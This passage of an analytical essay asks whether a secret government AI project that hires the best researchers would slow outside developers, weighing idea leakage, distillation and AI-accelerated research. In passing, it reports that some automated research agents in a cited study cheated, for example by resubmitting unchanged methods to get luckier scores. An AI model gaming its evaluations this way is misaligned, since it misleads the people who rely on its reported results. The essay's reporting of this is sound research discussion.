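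The Soviet Union could also spend as much as it wanted on rockets. An outside developer with few chips would be in a much weaker position, so Paperclip is a better guide to how a rival state would fare than to how a university or small company would.

The International Science and Technology Center helped people who had lost their income. Many weapons scientists went months without wages after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1992 Russian officials stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the Center, which opened in 1994 and gave grants to tens of thousands of scientists.

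The best evidence that such grants worked is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no clear difference. The survey recorded only what scientists said they would consider, and those who won Western grants may have had better prospects anyway.

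It was also hard to get the money to the right people. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined a similar Department of Energy programme and found that over half the scientists in the projects it reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Many of the Center's own grant-holders stayed at their old institutes and worked on its projects part-time. Russia eventually withdrew, and the Center moved to Kazakhstan.

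An AI programme would face a harder task in two respects. A few hundred dollars a month made a big difference to an unpaid Russian physicist, but many AI researchers are already rich. The physicist also needed a government with uranium or a missile factory to do any harm, while an AI researcher may need only a modest cluster and some colleagues.

### How ideas get out

A project could keep every employee and still lose its secrets. The Manhattan Project employed many of the Allies' best physicists and kept them in a guarded town in New Mexico. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of the American one.

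The table lists the ways AI methods now spread from leading companies and what would happen to each if a project published nothing and released no models.

| Route | Example | Under a silent project |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Google's paper on the Transformer | Closed |
| Distillation | Training on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude | Closed for new models; old ones remain available |
| Reconstruction from hints | Copies of AlphaFold 2 and of OpenAI's o1 | Mostly closed, since outsiders would rarely learn that anything new existed |
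| Conversation | Gossip among friends at different companies | Open, unless staff are cut off from everyone else |
| Job moves | Researchers who go from OpenAI to Mistral | Open whenever somebody leaves |

AI researchers already share many ideas through conversation. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that the information from working at a frontier company is about as useful as knowing now what outsiders will know in 2.5 months. Company staff whom Shlegeris asked gave a similar median answer.

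This is a short lead, but the estimate is for someone unusually well connected, whose friends at AI companies sometimes mention things that sound like important trade secrets. It also concerns information that helps make AI safe. Shlegeris thinks the companies' algorithms have been the least important part of that information, so we can't use the figure to estimate how long a rival would need to match their training methods.

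Some of the examples are about algorithms, though. Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it. The rule is easy to pass on because anyone can remember that a model should train on roughly 20 tokens for each of its parameters. A huge collection of training data is much harder to memorize. If most recent progress has come from better data, as Patel and Han found, then researchers can share only part of that progress by talking.

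Shlegeris also guesses that a technical employee learns more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, even though companies limit which secrets each employee learns. If he's right, one engineer who talked to outsiders could reveal many of a project's secrets.

### Copying without inside help

Outsiders can often work out a method once they know it exists. In late 2020, DeepMind announced the results of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly matched it within seven months, despite having little information about how it worked. The team, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, had heard a conference talk, but DeepMind hadn't yet published its paper or code.

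The history of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, suggests that secrecy can work for a while. By Shlegeris's account, OpenAI had the main result by November 2023 and released o1 in September 2024. Newspapers reported rumours of a project called Q* at the start of that period, but no rival released a comparable model before o1. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. The release of o1 didn't necessarily cause this, since rivals may already have been working on similar ideas. But it showed that the approach worked, and Epoch AI thinks such proof leads other companies to put much more effort into copying.

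Competitors can also train their own models on a released model's outputs, a method called distillation. DeepSeek used outputs from R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The smaller model scored 62% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%, and 94% on mathematics, compared with R1's 97%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34% on the science questions but 84% on mathematics. Distillation can work with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its use of Claude.

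Epoch AI concludes that all this probably wouldn't let a company with a tenth of the compute keep up with the leaders. Copying takes time, and a new training run might add three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. Distillation helps more. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, partly because a model that reasons well in many settings still needs its own reinforcement learning.

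Another of Epoch's reasons is that the leaders can also copy their smaller rivals, but this affects only who is ahead, not how long a compute limit lasts.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They compare a developer with a constant training budget to one whose budget grows exponentially, and assume that both benefit equally from better algorithms. On any measure with a maximum, such as a test score, the poorer developer eventually catches up. If the best algorithms stayed inside a project, the poorer developer would still reach a fixed score, but later.

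### Losing ideas and losing people

Outside developers could easily lose more from a project's secrecy than from its hiring, because the leading companies would stop sharing papers, hints and models.

Suppose outside developers get half their progress from the leading companies' ideas and models and half from their own work. Secrecy stops three quarters of the progress that comes from the leading companies. The project hires away 45% of outside research labour, which slows progress from the outsiders' own work to 74% of its former speed if labour and compute have equal exponents. The table shows how long outsiders would need to close a 100-fold shortfall, with constant compute and an outside rate of 3 before the secrecy and hiring.

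| Measure | Speed of outside progress | Years to close the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 4.2 |
| Hiring only | 87% | 4.8 |
| Secrecy only | 63% | 6.7 |
| Both | 50% | 8.5 |

Secrecy alone adds two and a half years, and hiring alone adds about seven months. But if secrecy is already in place, hiring adds another 21 months, because outsiders who can't copy depend more on their own researchers. The 21-month figure is the right one for the comparison in the first section, where the leading companies publish nothing in either scenario.

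Nobody has measured what share of outside progress comes from the leading companies. In this example, secrecy matters more than hiring if that share is above about a quarter, or above 42% if hiring takes 80% of outside labour.

The example treats copying and research as separate, but copying also takes skill. Baker, whose team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, later shared a Nobel Prize. If a project had hired the few laboratories of that quality, DeepMind's conference talk would have been much less useful to everyone else. So hiring top researchers would slow progress elsewhere partly because the people left behind are worse at copying.

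The more doubtful assumption is that secrecy could stop three quarters of the flow. The AI Futures Project has roughly guessed how much of a project's algorithmic progress would reach outsiders, though it says its members aren't security experts. If the project published nearly everything, only about 67% would get out, because some of the progress consists of things like large datasets that would stay inside. If the staff worked behind a security barrier but could come and go, 47% would get out. That would fall to 14% only if they lived on site and could not communicate with anyone outside.

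By these guesses, a project whose staff went home in the evening would stop only 30% of the ideas that full publication would have passed on. With that figure in the example, hiring and secrecy together would give 5.8 years, compared with 8.5 in the table. Stopping three quarters would require something close to the live-in arrangement. Researchers would probably dislike that, and those with the most job options would be the most likely to refuse. A government might therefore have to choose between attracting most of the best researchers and keeping the project's ideas secret.

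If the project made discoveries twice as fast as the companies it replaced, and a quarter of those discoveries still got out, the 8.5 years would shrink to 6.8.

### Should the ideas be secret?

Scher and colleagues would prefer that nobody make the discoveries, and their ban on publishing and teaching is meant to stop any that are made from spreading. They fear sudden drops in the compute that a dangerous model needs, as well as the steady fall. A single invention, or an approach to AI that needs few chips, could make a compute limit ineffective with little warning.

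The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends nearly the opposite of keeping ideas inside one project. It is the full version of Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the version its designers prefer, almost all frontier research would be public, including code and experiment records. Trained models and some of the data would stay inside the data centres, where any member of the public could buy computing time and run experiments.

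Advocates of publishing AI research openly have several reasons for wanting this. The people who best understand a company's models usually work for it, so officials who want to know whether a model is safe must rely on experts with a conflict of interest. If the evidence were public, anyone could check it. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if their competitors could read about it at once. And more companies could catch up, so no small group would control all the best AI.

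The plan's designers accept that secret projects would read the research too. To limit the damage, they want most progress to come from larger training runs. In the scenario, a covert project has around 500,000 H100-equivalent chips when the world has about 200 million. Governments would also agree to ban some new methods before anyone developed them.

One reader of *AI 2040* objected that this leaves out the most powerful way to slow progress, punishing researchers for sharing discoveries. The reader argued that AI has advanced mainly because people shared their ideas freely, and cited the Transformer paper. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if governments were willing and could find a way to limit the harm.

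Another participant asked what would happen if the US and Chinese governments shared a very efficient algorithm and hid it from everyone else. Each could then run it without the other knowing. Keeping an idea from the public doesn't help much if the governments that already have it are the most likely to cheat.

Much of the disagreement is about what the next big discovery will be like. If it could make dangerous AI possible on a modest computer, publishing it would be a disaster. People without many chips would benefit less from reading about it if, like the Transformer, it saved far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. One commenter on *AI 2040* would restrict chips heavily and let work on algorithms continue, and thinks that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

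Neither plan relies on slowing everyone else by hiring the best researchers. Hiring would slow outsiders most if a project kept making discoveries and kept them secret, as Hausenloy and colleagues intend for MAGIC. A project with better researchers would also have more secrets to protect.

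## Whether AI systems can replace the missing researchers

Outside developers who had lost their best colleagues and could no longer read the leading companies' papers could still use AI systems. How much of the loss these systems could make up for depends on which parts of the work they can do.

If AI can do everything an elite researcher does, including deciding what to try next, outside developers can replace departing researchers by running more copies of it, and the project's hiring slows them less. But if AI only writes the code and monitors the experiments, a researcher who is good at deciding what to try can direct far more work than before, and outside developers lose more when that person joins the project. Companies would then also have a reason to give their best researchers a larger share of the chips.

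The table compares these possibilities for the earlier example, in which the project hires people who supplied 80% of outside research labour. In each row with AI, AI would raise outside labour to five times its old level if nobody left. Labour and compute have equal exponents, and compute stays constant.

| What AI does | Outside labour if nobody leaves | Outside labour after the hiring | Speed compared with the same AI and no hiring | Speed compared with no AI and no hiring |
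|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.2 | 45% | 45% |
| Adds workers as good as the elite | 5 | 4.2 | 92% | 205% |
| Makes everyone five times as productive | 5 | 1 | 45% | 100% |
| Makes the elite 5.75 times as productive and everyone else twice | 5 | 0.4 | 28% | 63% |

With four fifths of the labour gone, AI has to multiply the remaining researchers' output by five to restore the old rate of progress outside the project. Hiring would still slow outsiders, because with the elite researchers and the same AI they would move 2.2 times as fast. But the compute limit would erode as quickly as it did before the project existed.

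### What AI does inside the leading companies

By mid-August 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw fewer people come, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. But high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI calls the system a "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under direction.

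In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that the increase doesn't measure ability alone, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

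OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The compute answer implies a multiplier of about 1.4, if research output is equally sensitive to labor and compute. Both are well short of five, although people may be bad at answering such questions, and some may have imagined losing only their weakest colleagues.

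Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but did none of the work entirely on its own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses "leading" to mean roughly that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

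A company might prefer a more independent judge than its own model. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how much faster researchers work. If AI took over 26% of their work completely and the rest took as long as before, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, AI would have to do 80% of the work or make the remaining tasks much quicker. It already speeds up some of those tasks, since Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work.

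### Whether Anthropic has already passed the fivefold mark

The most thorough outside investigation found a much larger effect than OpenAI's survey suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about models, compute and staff. The team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

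That doubling is for AI capabilities overall, and researchers' own work must have sped up by more. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

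Labour is also only one input to algorithmic progress. If it has the same weight as experiment compute, labour has to increase by the square of the increase in progress, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the labour figure is now around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

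"Labour" here is a stricter measure than headcount. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth more than nine extra colleagues for each researcher, because a larger team has to divide the work and coordinate. So an outside group with five times as many agents would not necessarily have five times the effective labour.

Other estimates of the gain needed to double overall progress differ. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times, and puts the likely figure from the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times more than the gain it was then seeing.

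If Cotra is right, Anthropic's researchers have already passed the fivefold mark. But Lorica notes that METR's estimate of overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Applying the same reasoning to 1.4 gives only about a threefold labour gain, before allowing for causes other than AI. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its team had found most informative, so outsiders can't check which end of the range is more likely.

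We also cannot tell why OpenAI's survey implies 1.7 and Cotra's calculation implies about ten. The companies have different models, and a survey of what people would trade is very different from an inference about progress. Squaring an uncertain number makes it more uncertain. If labour's exponent were one third, as research budgets imply, Cotra's range of two to three would have to be cubed instead, giving a gain of 8 to 27. The fivefold target for outsiders does not depend on the exponent, provided that AI uses none of the compute they need for experiments.

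### Work that is easy to score and work that is not

AI does best when a short experiment produces a number that everyone accepts. Much algorithm research is like this. A researcher can test whether a new optimiser reaches the same error with less compute, whether a faster program for attention gives the same outputs, or whether one collection of text trains a small model better than another. It's much harder to score a decision to spend a year on an unproven approach, or to tell from a small model whether a method will still help a model a thousand times larger.

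In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents as researchers on ten easily scored faults of language models, such as stating something false under pressure or giving way to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read what the others had tried, proposed a training method, and trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several tests, and the agent tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

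The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

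Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had one attempt and could not revise it, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score. A fairer comparison might give each researcher 150 experiments too. But the result matters for hiring because the agents could try so many ideas. When each trial takes few resources, a developer without a researcher of excellent taste can test many ordinary ideas and keep the best.

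Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. If this were also true of training efficiency, outside developers wouldn't need elite researchers to tell their agents where to begin. But they would still need somebody to choose good tests, because agents that worked on a single test found methods that failed elsewhere. About 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 recorded runs involved cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score.

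There is less evidence on whether AI can decide what to try. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment in which Claude had to pick the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Its choice held up against the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is easier than choosing a project, because the researcher has already set the goal and the model already has much of the evidence. Some of the moments may also have been difficult because the researcher was about to make a mistake, which would make Claude look better by comparison.

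Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research, and people's use of AI has so far followed that division. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 coding sessions up to April 2026, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction, which is what we'd expect if AI made the best people more valuable.

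University scientists work in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists often asked AI for suggestions when exploring where to go next, but when developing a particular question, they usually supplied it themselves and had AI refine it. They followed up on about a third of the answers, and more often when the task needed more expertise.

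These habits could change quickly, and they may partly reflect caution. Even so, AI can't yet fill every ordinary research job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own research. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

In algorithmic research, AI is most likely to replace people who make many small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the historical gain came from the Transformer rather than from such improvements. But the original Transformer experiments were so small that an AI system with eight H100 chips could repeat them for a thousand different designs in about five months. Persistent agents might therefore find the next major architecture without anyone of Shazeer's ability if it already performs better in a small test, but they could test and discard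 it if its advantage appears only in large models.

### What outside developers could run

Anthropic, OpenAI, and Chen and colleagues all measured closed models, which a sanctioned project could take over and withdraw from everyone else. It couldn't withdraw open-weight models, because people worldwide have already downloaded them. An agreement could ban companies from hosting these models, but inspectors would struggle to find every privately stored copy.

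Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year later they are still some months behind. These comparisons cover only publicly available models. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between an outsider's AI and the project's would be wider.

A gap of several months matters more than it used to because the models are improving so fast. OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% of the shorter tasks to 46% in seven months, and Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading 26% in six. An open model half a year behind might therefore be a useful assistant to outsiders without running much research for them. This estimate is rough, since both companies also improved the software around their models and learned to use them better. The conclusion also won't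 hold for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that this improvement is becoming harder to measure.

Once the project began, whether outsiders got better models would depend on the agreement. Under "Intelsat for AGI", companies could still train with up to 10^27 FLOP and publish the results. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, outsiders could keep Kimi K2 but could not train a replacement from scratch in the same way, because K2 took about three times the permitted compute. If their training methods became three times as efficient each year, they could match K2 within the limit after about a year, and a stronger model would take longer. They could also train an existing model further for research work, which would take little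 compute compared with the original run.

Outsiders also need chips to run these models, which leaves fewer for experiments. A trillion-parameter model like K2 takes up about 500 gigabytes even when each parameter is compressed to four bits, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. A group with only eight H100s could therefore run the model or do experiments, but would have trouble doing both at once. It could alternate between the two, or use a smaller and less capable model.

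The table shows how this raises the fivefold target. The left column is the share of outsiders' compute used to run AI, and the other columns show how much AI must then multiply the remaining people's output to restore the old rate. The "Complements" column uses the earlier formula with ρ = −0.5.

| Compute spent on running AI | Equal exponents | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| One tenth | 5.6 | 5.6 |
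| One fifth | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Half | 10.0 | 14.6 |

Running AI researchers on a modest share of a group's chips changes the target little, but if they took half the chips, they would need to be two or three times as useful. If the agreement had also removed nine tenths of outside compute, AI would have to multiply people's output fiftyfold to restore the original rate. That figure assumes equal exponents and no chips set aside for running AI. In the complements case, outside progress could never exceed 40% of its original speed, however much AI labour was available, because there would be too few experiments.

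Costs also indicate how much computing this takes. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. That is $600,000 per person over a year of 250 working days, or $12 million for a university group of twenty. Work that is easy to score can be much cheaper. Chen and colleagues' agents each cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, plus the chips for training. A determined graduate student could pay for that, given an open model as good as Claude Opus 4.8.

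Compute becomes more important as AI does more of the research. Greenblatt expects a fivefold cut in compute to slow a company's progress about 3.5-fold if AI does all the research, compared with twofold if humans do it. His reason is that AI researchers run on compute, so the company would lose researchers as well as experiments. If the same relationships held for larger cuts, losing 90% of its compute would slow the company about 2.7-fold with human researchers and sixfold with AI ones.

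Full automation would therefore weaken the case for hiring people and strengthen the case for controlling chips. If a government hired every elite researcher but left large clusters outside the project, AI systems running on those clusters could do the researchers' work. Finding and shutting down most of the clusters would limit the AI researchers too.

### How the starting date changes the answer

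AI also changes how many years of delay a given slowdown causes. The next table uses the earlier 100-fold shortfall and threefold outside rate, with constant compute and equal exponents. It assumes that AI multiplies the output of everyone outside the project by the same amount and, as before, that the project takes 80% of the labour.

| AI multiplies outsiders' output by | Years left if nobody leaves | Years left after the hiring | Years gained |
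|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

In every row, the hiring cuts the pace of outside progress to 45% of what it would otherwise be, but the resulting delay falls from 5.2 years to 1.6 because faster progress leaves less time for the slowdown to extend. These figures leave out the chips needed to run AI and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, both of which would lengthen the delays in the later rows. If AI could substitute for elite researchers instead of multiplying everyone's work, the delay in the last row would be even shorter.

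A project started at the beginning of 2026 would have been close to the first row. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research that February, and the open models of the time were weaker. Outsiders would have had good AI help with programming, but too few people who knew how to use it for research.

If the project began now, outsiders would probably be somewhere between the first row and the third. OpenAI's survey suggests that even frontier agents multiply a researcher's output by less than two, while Cotra's estimate for Anthropic is about ten. Outsiders would have worse models than either company and far fewer chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a loose estimate that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much compute on their AI as members of the public do. Progress outside the project would therefore probably not return to its old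 rate immediately, unless Cotra's figure is right and open models had caught up with the models it is based on.

If current trends continued, a project starting in 2028 would face a very different situation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation of Anthropic's figures in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR's team saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted their analysis of possible bottlenecks. The extrapolation simply extends less than a year of data and could easily be wrong by years. But if it held, and developers kept publishing weights with a lag of several months, outsiders would have a capable automated researcher by the time the project opened. Hiring the best people would then do little to slow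 anyone with enough chips.

Developers might stop publishing weights well before then because of safety concerns, commercial secrecy or government pressure. The date of the last strong open release could therefore matter more than the date of the treaty. A government that planned to rely on hiring would have to worry about releases during the negotiations, since a model published a month before the agreement took effect would be available to outsiders throughout the agreement.

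If open models could do the engineering but not choose the research direction, their value would depend on whether the remaining fifth of the labour included people with good judgement. A covert team of 30 experienced researchers, each directing many agents, might do the work of several hundred people. The same agents would be less useful to several hundred people who had never chosen an experiment. Such agents would therefore increase the damage from each elite researcher the project failed to recruit.

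Meanwhile the project would have the best researchers, the strongest AI and the most chips, so its own progress might speed up greatly. Suppose it would otherwise have progressed threefold a year, and AI doubles its speed, making that ninefold. Outsiders who had lost 80% of their labour, and whose AI gave them no extra help, would progress about 1.6-fold a year. The project's lead in algorithms would then grow about 5.5-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold. Outsiders would still close their 100-fold shortfall in 9.4 years, and sooner only if some of the project's new discoveries, or the AI that had made them, reached them.
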